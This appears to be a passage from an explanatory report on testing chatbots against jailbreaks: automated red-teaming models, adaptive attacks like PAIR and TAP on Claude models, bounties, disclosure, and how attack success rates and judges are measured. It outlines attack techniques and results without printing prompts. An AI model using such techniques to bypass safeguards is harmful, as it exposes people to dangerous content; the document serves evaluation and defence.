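Wallace and colleagues then tried GPT-Red on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest in late 2025. It found working attacks in far more of them than the human contestants had. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without practising on the target.

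This is impressive, but the comparison covers only prompt injections, so it doesn't show whether GPT-Red would also beat people at jailbreaking. In training, GPT-Red could sometimes see the target's full record and the probabilities behind its words, which an outside attacker usually can't. OpenAI also trains its production models against GPT-Red and its precursors, so their resistance to GPT-Red is weaker evidence of robustness than resistance to an unfamiliar attacker would be. OpenAI does test them on other attacks too.

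An automated attacker can find only the failures that the system scoring its attacks recognises. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a small open-weight model trained to attack other models in pursuit of any goal stated in ordinary language. Models and other automatic detectors scored the attacks, but the paper acknowledges that for some goals only a specialist could tell whether an answer was harmful. The attacking model was also not trained or tested specifically for languages other than English, so it could easily miss weaknesses that a bilingual tester would find quickly.

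### An automated test of Claude

In a June 2026 study, researchers with no connection to Anthropic ran a large automated test of this kind on two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. They later added Fable 5.1 and judged all the results again.

The study used 7,826 harmful goals, in ten categories and 55 subcategories, and four families of attack. Two of these, PAIR and TAP, repeatedly adapt their attempts to the target's answers. PAIR refines a single line of attempts, while TAP branches into several, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. PAP rewrites a request once in a persuasive form, for example as part of a legitimate training course. h4rm3l combines known disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it up, and does not adapt to the target's answers. The software made hundreds of thousands of attempts in total, with no human expert guiding them.

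A panel of five leading models judged every apparent success, and the researchers counted it only if at least four agreed. They first used three judges and a simple majority, but one judge accepted almost everything and in effect decided the vote. The stricter panel cut confirmed harmful answers from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5.

Fixed disguises almost never worked. In campaigns of 50,000 attempts, the panel confirmed at most 0.2% as successful. Successful attacks reframed the request but kept its wording readable, and most needed only one or two rounds of refinement. In the 2023 research on GPT-4, a standard encoding was enough to get forbidden answers. The difference suggests that safety training now covers the well-known disguises.

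Only TAP and PAP ran in full against all three models. The table shows their combined success rate over all goals, then each attack's success rate among only the prompts that the model answered.

| Model | Both attacks, all goals | TAP, answered prompts only | PAP, answered prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 12.1% | 9.5% |

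The adaptive search broke all three models at similar rates, but the persuasive rewriting worked much better on some than on others. Unanswered prompts also seem to account for much of Fable 5's low overall figure. The newest model did worst, which is a reason for companies to repeat their tests after even minor updates.

How often attacks succeeded also depended on the subject. Fable 5 gave almost no harmful answers on cybersecurity, and its rate of harmful answers stayed below 10% in the other categories. Opus 4.8's rate was above 10% in several categories, including cybersecurity and crime. Requests that used child safety as a pretext were among the most successful against both models.

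The study has several limits. A software fault stopped the PAIR attack on Fable 5 after 27 of the 55 subcategories, and the attack on Opus 4.8 covered only 38, so the PAIR results do not allow a fair comparison. The judges were all language models, which can miss subtle harm or give credit to fluent but useless answers. The researchers also did not reproduce the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of a finished product, and they expected these safeguards to lower the success rates further. The results are better evidence of which attacks work on these models than of how often a Claude user could get a harmful answer.

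### Paid schemes and public contests

Makers also pay outsiders to attack their products, usually through a bug bounty, a standing offer of money for each serious weakness reported. Anthropic invited independent testers to attack an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around its models. It later held a public contest. HackerOne, which runs such schemes as a business, describes the contest in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets out the company's current offer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) began as a scheme for one model, and in July OpenAI (2026) made it ongoing and doubled the main reward.

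| Scheme | What testers had to do | People and effort | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invited testers | Get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions | 183 people, over 3,000 hours in two months | Up to $15,000 |
| Anthropic, public contest | Pass eight levels | 339 people, over 300,000 chats | $55,000 paid to four teams |
| Anthropic, current scheme | Find a universal jailbreak that answers a set of harmful biology questions | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 for each new one |
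| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Find one prompt that answers five biology questions without setting off moderation | Accepted applicants | $25,000, later $50,000 |

These schemes reach people the maker would never have hired, and they test a model with its filters in place. In the public contest, one team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, and another did so with a borderline-universal one. The other two winning teams needed several jailbreaks.

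The bounty rules keep the search narrow. OpenAI's original scheme covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, its coding tool, so a clean result would have provided little information about ChatGPT on the web. A biology bounty gives testers no reason to look for weaknesses in areas such as fraud or self-harm. If nobody claims the reward, the safeguards may be strong, or the best attackers may have stayed away. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion which submissions deserve payment, so outsiders can't easily tell how many near misses there were.

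### Government institutes

Government testers can get access that bounty hunters do not have. According to Burges Salmon, the AI Security Institute tested versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent without the usual refusals and could read the reasoning of the system that monitored them for safety. The institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its product, policy enforcement and classifier training in response.

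Few governments can do this on the same scale. The New York Times reports that the British institute has about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart, CAISI, will receive about $10 million this year. The British institute has no power to regulate and does not learn how companies train their leading models. It shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so the best-informed tests may be of little use to an ordinary buyer.

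After the trouble with Fable 5, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Under this voluntary arrangement, officials can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.

### What testers disclose, and when

Security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish. Some AI testers have adapted this practice. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that it will generally tell the developer first and wait no longer than 60 days before telling the public. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem.

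Transluce applies this rule to flaws that could soon cause concrete harm and have a feasible technical fix. The rule covers universal jailbreaks, but Transluce handles most problems with a model's behaviour, such as flattery or hate speech, case by case, because there may be no fix to wait for and early publication may help people choose a safer product. Transluce may also warn other developers if it thinks an attack would work on their systems.

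Even when it publishes, Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, such as how to make dangerous materials. It may also withhold some attack prompts to test whether the chatbot's maker has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the published examples.

Bounty schemes are more secretive. Participants in Anthropic's scheme sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's participants also sign a non-disclosure agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that many developers offer outsiders no way to report jailbreaks, and that those accepting reports impose overly broad agreements and grade the reports by undisclosed rules. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to assess jailbreaks, warn the affected companies and arrange publication.

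Private disclosure works best when the maker controls every copy. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off all users' access to Fable 5 within hours of a government order. The maker of an open-weight model can't do that, because downloaded copies keep running, with the same weakness, on machines it doesn't control. It can release a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to install it. Davies has seen much less progress in protecting open-weight models than in protecting closed ones. Transluce therefore takes particular care with dangerous details about open-weight models. Waiting 60 days does little good if no fix can reach the people who would misuse the model, though it gives companies that run their own copies time to add filters.

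### Publication and secrecy

The argument for secrecy is that once someone has written a jailbreak down, anyone can copy it without further work. It may also work on other companies' models, and the chatbot's maker may need weeks to respond. A draft severity scale from Anthropic reflects this concern. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability an attacker gains, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that is already public gets the maximum score for ease of obtaining it, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero.

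Secrecy leaves buyers with only the makers' word for how well the safeguards work. Openness may also improve security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have said that bounty schemes for getting round safeguards could help in the same way that disclosing vulnerabilities has made ordinary software safer. A maker that expects a bypass to be published also has more reason to fix it quickly.

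The Fable 5 affair shows what can go wrong when few people have seen the evidence. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon took its report to US officials on a Thursday night, and by the next evening the government had placed Fable 5 under export controls. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1.

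Anthropic said the technique had revealed only routine defensive work, and that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions normal defenders would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells cloud services, would not discuss the details. While the model was offline, its customers could not independently judge who was right.

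If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, the finding would rate very low on its scale, because a jailbreak that gives attackers no new ability gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores. Anthropic published the scale after the dispute and has an interest in a low rating, although it is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Testers can address much of the concern on both sides by publishing a test's design, its success rates and the kinds of harm involved, while withholding the prompts and the dangerous answers. The June study of Claude did roughly this, printing only short excerpts that stopped before any usable instructions. But outsiders can't fully check a result without the prompts. Evaluators at a meeting summarised by the AI Security Institute recognised that openness about methods can also make dangerous results easier to repeat, and left open what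 they should share. It would help buyers if makers at least let bounty hunters describe, in general terms, jailbreaks that have since been fixed.

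## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate, or ASR, is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts:

ASR = successes ÷ attempts

Most published results about jailbreaks are attack success rates, the fraction of attempts that succeed. Testers differ in what they count as an attempt and what they count as a success. In one 2026 experiment, the same attack on the same three models scored 96% or 3%, depending on how the researchers judged the answers.

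### The margin of error

Suppose a tester sends n prompts and a share p of them succeed. Another n prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different share. The usual way to express this is an approximate 95% range, which runs from p minus the half-width to p plus the half-width:

half-width = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) applies this formula to tests of 15 closed models by Cisco, which sells AI security products. Single-message attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 2.74% of 2,006 attempts, or about 55 times. The half-width is 0.7 percentage points, giving a range of roughly 2.0% to 3.5%. Multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker adapts over a conversation, succeeded 24.68% of the time. The 15 models faced 6,986 of these, or roughly 466 each, which gives a half-width of 3.9 points.

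The multi-turn margin is probably too narrow. The formula treats every attack as independent, but the 6,986 attacks came from 1,456 conversations. Attacks within one conversation share a history and probably tend to succeed or fail together. If all the attacks in a conversation had the same outcome, GPT-5.4's result would rest on about 97 independent observations, and the half-width would be 8.6 points. Even a margin that wide is far too small to explain the gap between 2.74% and 24.68%.

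The formula is also unreliable when the success rate is near zero. If none of n attacks succeeds, it gives a half-width of zero, which wrongly implies that no attack could ever succeed. A better estimate is that the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n. After 2,006 attacks with no successes, that limit is 0.15%, or one or two successes per thousand attempts.

None of this arithmetic corrects for the choice of prompts. Cisco's team deliberately included many attacks with high success rates and tested the models without the filters of a finished product. The 2.74% therefore applies to a hard set of prompts, and Conley and Chang warn against using their results to estimate how often such failures happen in real use.

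### What repeated tries do

An attacker who fails can try again. If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 2.74% chance of working, an attacker has a 24% chance of at least one success in ten tries, about 50% in 25, and 94% in 100. The figure for ten tries is close to GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate. A conversation gives an attacker several tries, so some of the difference between Cisco's two rates may come from the extra tries rather than from gradual persuasion.

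Real tries are not independent, however. An average of 2.74% could mean that every prompt has the same small chance of working, or that 55 prompts work every time and the other 1,951 never do. In the second case, sending each prompt 25 times would leave the rate at 2.74%. Most models presumably fall between these extremes. The formula therefore gives an upper limit for an attacker who only resends the same prompts.

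In CAISI's hijacking tests, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts almost certain success after 25 attempts, but CAISI found 80%. Some tasks evidently stayed hard however many times the testers tried.

An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. A provider that monitors for abuse can make later attempts less likely to succeed. OpenAI's Astra refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, so the 25th attempt may be more likely to be refused than the first. A tester can find out which effect is stronger only by making repeated attempts against the product itself.

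### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons between rates that measure different things. The researchers all work for Microsoft, which sells chatbots, but they mainly criticize academic papers. They found jailbreak papers making comparisons much like setting a new drug's two-year survival rate against an old drug's three-year rate.

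Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the rate a test produces from what the tester wants to know, the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability is undefined until the tester specifies which harmful requests an attacker might make, what the attacker can do and how often, and which answers would really be harmful. A comparison of two rates is sound if it meets two conditions. It must make sense to compare the two underlying probabilities for the claim at issue, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must accurately measure its own probability, which they call measurement validity. Collecting more data does not help with either condition, because a larger sample reduces only the effect of chance.

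An attack's success rate depends partly on how many tries it gets. In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies a model's settings to get a harmful answer. They reported that it succeeded against a Llama 2 model 89% of the time, compared with 31% for GCG, an older automated search. But Generation Exploitation generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got a single answer at the end of its search. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer will succeed at least once in 392 answers about 98% of the time. The two rates therefore do not show which attack is better.

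The example also shows that the name "attack success rate" can mislead. Papers like these report the share of harmful requests that the model eventually answered, which leaves out the hundreds of failed attempts before a success.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna, a small open-weight model, by changing how many answers each attack was allowed per request. One attack repeatedly rewrites the request, and the other wraps it in a science-fiction story. The rewriting attack succeeded 64% of the time when allowed up to 25 answers, and the story attack succeeded 32% of the time when allowed one. When both were allowed up to five, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the story attack's rose to 66%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate starting points to one, so the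 number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

Success rates can also differ because of the requests used to test the models. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreaks using 160 requests that were meant to break the rules of large AI providers. Without a jailbreak, the models answered 31% to 52% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy at the time, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The success rates above 80% that Chu and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that category are therefore weak evidence that those models were unsafe.

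Comparisons between subjects have a related problem, because nobody has made sure that requests about crime, for example, are as difficult as requests about adult content. This makes one finding of the June 2026 study of Claude described earlier less certain. The study found that Fable 5 did better on cybersecurity than on other subjects, but the cybersecurity goals may have been easier to recognise as harmful. The problem doesn't affect the study's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity, since both models faced the same goals.

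The judge can change the result even when the attack and the prompts stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored one attack with two judges. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed which model appeared more resistant to the attack.

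Testers also disagree about what counts as harm, such as whether to include unusable instructions. Even a precise rule can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus". The tester could apply that rule without error but would learn nothing about safety.

### Asking the same question fifty times

To show how much the number of tries matters, Chouldechova and colleagues ran an experiment without a jailbreak. They sent each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, unchanged, 50 times to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, one of the safest in the original comparison. They used a very high temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The best of the 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same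 model with about the same number of tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

A companion experiment on the larger 13-billion-parameter model suggests why this works. Raising the temperature hardly changed the average success rate of a single answer, which stayed around 20% except at the highest settings. But fewer requests had practically no chance of succeeding, so more succeeded at least once in 49 tries, even though many became less likely to succeed on any one try. Two models with the same average success rate on a single try can therefore differ greatly in how well they withstand an attacker who keeps trying.

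The 83% is probably too high. Chouldechova and colleagues judged the answers with the classifier released alongside Generation Exploitation, and they note that Chu and colleagues used a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues used the same classifier in a similar experiment, in which Llama 2 answered 50 unchanged harmful requests 100 times each at an ordinary temperature. The classifier counted 80% of the requests as successes, while a language model that graded the content of the answers counted 50%. One of the researchers, reading the answers informally, estimated about 42%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

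If the classifier overcounted successes as much in the earlier experiment, plain repetition actually succeeded on about 45% of the requests. A stricter judge would presumably have lowered the published jailbreaks' scores too. Chouldechova and colleagues still seem right to recommend that anyone who presents a new jailbreak using the best of many tries should show that it beats sending the plain request the same number of times.

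### How judges distort the rate

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real success, and it can raise a false alarm by counting a failed attack as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect of both on the rate that a tester should expect to measure:

measured ASR = (share of real successes recognised × true ASR) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true ASR))

In their example, attacks on two systems each succeed 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different errors on each system. On the first, it recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. Readers could not detect this problem if a paper reported only the judge's overall accuracy.

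False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. The research group FAR.AI uses three automated graders and counts an attack as successful only when all three scores are high enough. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked this combined judge against human labels on 600 answers. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, which is cautious by the field's standards. Even with this judge, a model that never produced a harmful answer would have a measured success rate of 2.3%, while a model with a true rate of 50% would have a measured rate of 39%.

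GPT-5.4's single-message rate in the Cisco test was 2.74%. Cisco used its own labelling process, and Conley and Chang did not recheck the outcomes, so it is unclear how much of that small figure comes from judge error.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false alarm just as they raise the chance of a real success. If a judge with a 2.3% false-alarm rate scored 25 harmless answers to one request, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one answer 44% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because the errors are probably not independent: a judge that misclassifies one answer tends to misclassify similar ones. A success rate based on the best of many answers still needs a more accurate judge than one based on single answers.

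The same judge can also be more accurate on some systems than on others. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels. Their accuracy ranged from 69% to 82% on answers from undefended models, and from 75% to 90% on answers from defended models. A before-and-after test of a new defence may therefore partly measure a change in the judge's mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports the false-alarm rate alongside accuracy because false alarms inflate the measured attack success rate.

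In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and judged the answers in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrases from a list of refusals. The second used the classifier from Generation Exploitation. The third used a Qwen3 model to check whether the answer was a refusal and grade how specific and convincing it was. The table gives average success rates across the three models.

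| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks when scored by two of the judges and last when scored by the Qwen3 grader. When the researchers read the 50 Vicuna answers that the scoring software had selected, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. On the science-fiction attack, the classifier counted no successes while the grader counted more than a third, so the classifier is not simply more lenient than the grader.

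Nguyen and colleagues did not check the Qwen3 grader against independent labels, and they ran the full experiment only once, on models far weaker than today's leading chatbots. The exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. The failure of keyword matching is more likely to, because any model can avoid refusal phrases without being useful to an attacker.

### Convincing answers that are wrong

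An answer can be detailed and relevant but still incorrect. Wu and colleagues, whose stricter standard rejected up to half of the recorded successes in some benchmarks, also tested how well existing judges detect false answers. They used 154 answers that models had deliberately got wrong, and five common judging methods accepted between 57% and 96% of them as successful jailbreaks.

Wu and colleagues' own method splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each, checks whether the steps are in a workable order and gives an overall score. It still accepted 42% of the false answers. The figure fell to 18% with a different language model and search service, so the result depends heavily on the software used. The researchers also did not confirm that every answer was wrong, and some of the accepted ones may have been correct by accident.

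In another test, Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps in 137 ordinary how-to guides so that at least one step in each came before something it depended on. A judge using the scoring rules of StrongREJECT, a well-known jailbreak benchmark, changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had originally accepted, compared with 61% for their own method.

The StrongREJECT judge accepted 96% of the deliberately false answers. Yet it matched human labels on 92% of 262 answers, slightly more than any other method in the study, probably because people without specialist knowledge also go by how convincing an answer looks. Agreement with human labels, the usual evidence that a judge is reliable, is therefore poor evidence that it can recognise instructions that would not work. FAR.AI's 600 labels have the same limitation, because its red-teamers were not subject specialists and checked whether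 an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was right.

More careful judging costs more. Wu and colleagues' method needs about eight model calls per answer. Judging 1,000 answers costs about $200 and takes nine hours if they are processed one after another. Judging the hundreds of thousands of attempts in the June study of Claude this way would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. Wu and colleagues suggest running a quick judge first and using the full check only for doubtful or dangerous answers, which would be cheaper, but they have not tested this.

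### Hours and money

An ASR measures how often a particular set of attacks gets through. This is useful to a company that expects many casual attempts on its chatbot, provided the tested attacks resemble those attempts. It is less useful for judging the risk from someone who wants help with a weapon and will keep trying until an attack works. To assess that risk, testers have tried to measure how many hours or how much money it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

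Hours of expert work measure how long a safeguard holds out against skilled people who adapt to it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses this measure and found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. An ASR could have hidden that improvement. The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so both models would have scored 100% if it had recorded only whether its experts eventually succeeded.

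The drawback is that a search by one team gives one number, with no margin of error, and another team might have been faster or luckier. The result also depends on which attacks are already public. The ten-minute break that Davies described, for example, relied on an existing attack.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. Timm and colleagues' software combines known techniques at random and tests 1,000 combinations on each model. It tries each combination on a few harmful goals first, then tests the more promising ones on more goals. A combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the 72 goals in a subject such as chemistry or cyberattacks. The estimated cost of finding one depends mainly on the price of the tests and on how many combinations qualify,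 and it varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models.

This measure is easier to repeat than a count of expert hours. The 75% threshold also makes false alarms almost harmless, because a judge that mistakes 2.3% of failures for successes will not lift a useless method to 75%. Missed successes are a bigger problem. With FAR.AI's average error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of the goals would score about 69% and not count. The software has therefore probably missed some universal jailbreaks and overestimated the cost of finding one. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that the judge's errors are similar enough across models to leave the ranking unchanged.

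A real attacker's costs would also differ from the dollar figures. The figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and Timm and colleagues describe them as only a relative comparison for attackers without it. The tests exclude attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which cost more to run but can work better against strong safeguards. When an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations, the number of universal jailbreaks found in the two weaker models rose roughly tenfold. Someone with that experience would spend less on testing, but the estimate leaves out the cost of acquiring it.

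For models that yielded no universal jailbreak, FAR.AI can give only a minimum cost for finding one. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, about 0.3% of all combinations could still work. The software can produce more than 100 million combinations, so that would be hundreds of thousands of working ones.

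## How well the leading closed chatbots resist jailbreaks

Among the closed chatbots that outsiders compared in 2026, those from Anthropic and OpenAI were the hardest to jailbreak, and Grok and Gemini were much easier. Cisco and FAR.AI, which ran the two main comparisons, both found this, although they used different attacks, measures and model versions. Every company's chatbot can still be jailbroken, and the UK's AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

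### Single messages and whole conversations

In a comparison published for Cisco in May 2026, Conley and Chang sent 2,006 single messages to each of 15 closed models, or 30,090 in all. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona, split a task into pieces or escalate gradually. The table gives the attack success rates for nine of the models. Against the other six, four from Anthropic and two small ones from OpenAI, multi-turn attacks succeeded between 12.18% and 16.20% of the time.

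| Model | Single messages | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
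| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 ranked far above Nova 2 Lite on single-message rates, but in conversation Nova 2 Lite ranked first and GPT-5.4 ranked tenth. The single-message and conversation rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models.

The single-message and multi-turn tests used different attacks, so part of each gap probably comes from the choice of attacks. All three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks much better than single messages, which is hard to explain if a conversation simply gives the attacker more chances.

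Conley and Chang also sorted the conversations by strategy. Averaged over all the models, gradual escalation worked least often (20.04%) and role-play most often (29.89%). Within each strategy, success rates against the most and least resistant models differed by roughly 80 to 89 percentage points, so the choice of model mattered far more than the attacker's strategy.

The subjects of the attacks ranged from trivial to grave. Single-message attacks succeeded most often when they sought hate speech (27.53%), profanity (26.46%) or specialised advice (23.18%). Swearing on request is a much less serious failure than helping someone make a weapon. Multi-turn attacks about murder succeeded 61.33% of the time, and those about bomb threats 3.70%. Cisco made only 75 multi-turn attacks about murder and 54 about bomb threats across all the models. That is about five or fewer per model on each subject,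 too few to show which model is weakest on either.

Grok 4.1 Fast was much harder to jailbreak with reasoning on, a setting in which it works through a problem in writing before it answers. In the same tests, the success rate of multi-turn attacks was 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. Even if all the attacks within each conversation succeeded or failed together, the margins of error would be about 6 and 10 points, so chance can't explain the difference. A customer who turned reasoning off to save time or money might not know that the model had become much easier to manipulate. Conley and Chang argue that providers should publish the safety effects of such settings.

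A plausible explanation is that reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice a trick. Timm and colleagues gave this reason for running FAR.AI's tests mostly at or near each model's highest reasoning level, and added that written reasoning gives a monitoring system more to inspect. But reasoning is not protective in itself, since models trained to reason about mathematics and code became more willing to answer harmful requests in the self-jailbreaking research described earlier. The benefit probably depends on whether the maker has also trained the model to apply its safety rules while it reasons.

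Cisco's rates are a poor guide to how often a finished chatbot misbehaves, because Cisco used hard prompts, left out the filters of a finished product and did not recheck the outcomes. Some filters may still have applied, since outsiders can reach a closed model only through its provider's service. Cisco also sells security products, so it benefits from evidence that models are unsafe without extra protection. It has less reason to favour one model over another, so its ranking seems more trustworthy than its absolute rates.

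### What a reliable jailbreak costs

FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by testing four companies' models through their APIs, so the tests included the companies' own filters. It ran the tests in two rounds, in the weeks of June 29 and July 13, 2026.

The team wrote 72 harmful requests for each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical details with little or no innocent use, and half made a harmful aim obvious. Outside specialists reviewed the technical half and partly disagreed about some chemistry and explosives requests, where dangerous and industrial knowledge overlap. But the models refused almost all of those requests when asked plainly.

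The attacks combined 67 techniques. FAR.AI took most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them because makers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate widely. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak in a subject if it worked on at least 4 of 8 requests, then 12 of 24, and finally 54 of all 72. The software chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

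| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's set was half the size of the random one, so the raw counts understate the value of experience. About 6% of the random combinations broke Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. But the expert mostly found better ways to exploit the same weaknesses. Across the two models and five subjects, random and expert attacks did well on nearly the same pairs of model and subject, with a correlation of 0.93. Many of the expert's jailbreaks also worked in three or more subjects, while most of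 the random ones worked in only one.

FAR.AI also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak for either. In the June study of Claude, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers for nearly 6% of the test goals. Both results can be right, because an attack that works on only a few requests falls far below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

A newer model was not always safer. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. This may be because xAI concentrated on biology, though the test cannot show what the company changed.

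*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement of the results, overstates the Grok finding. It presents $58 as the cost of an attack that drew out harmful information in every subject tested. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that works in at least one subject, and none of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 met the standard in biology. The figure for cyberattacks alone, $24, more fairly illustrates how cheap an attack can be.

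The clean results need a similar qualification. The team tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had restored it with the stricter cybersecurity classifier built in response to Amazon's report, so the result doesn't show how well the version on sale in early June resisted attacks. FAR.AI also has an interest in the outcome. It wrote the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that every leading model should withstand, and suggests that governments require it when they buy AI systems. A test that two leading models pass and two fail is good publicity for the standard. FAR.AI has published enough about its method for others to challenge the result, though it gives the full details of the attacks only to governments, developers and established researchers.

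### Hours of expert effort

The AI Security Institute tests chatbots with skilled people who adapt to each system. Its best evidence of progress is still that one system took ten minutes to break and a later one took more than seven hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The testers had to invent a new jailbreak to break the later system, and the institute expects that a novice would have needed far longer.

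The institute's standard is demanding about accuracy in a way that FAR.AI's is not. The institute's jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, which makes it harder to dismiss the answers as fluent but wrong.

However, the institute reports that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems and that defenses were often much weaker for subjects other than biology, so seven hours is not typical.

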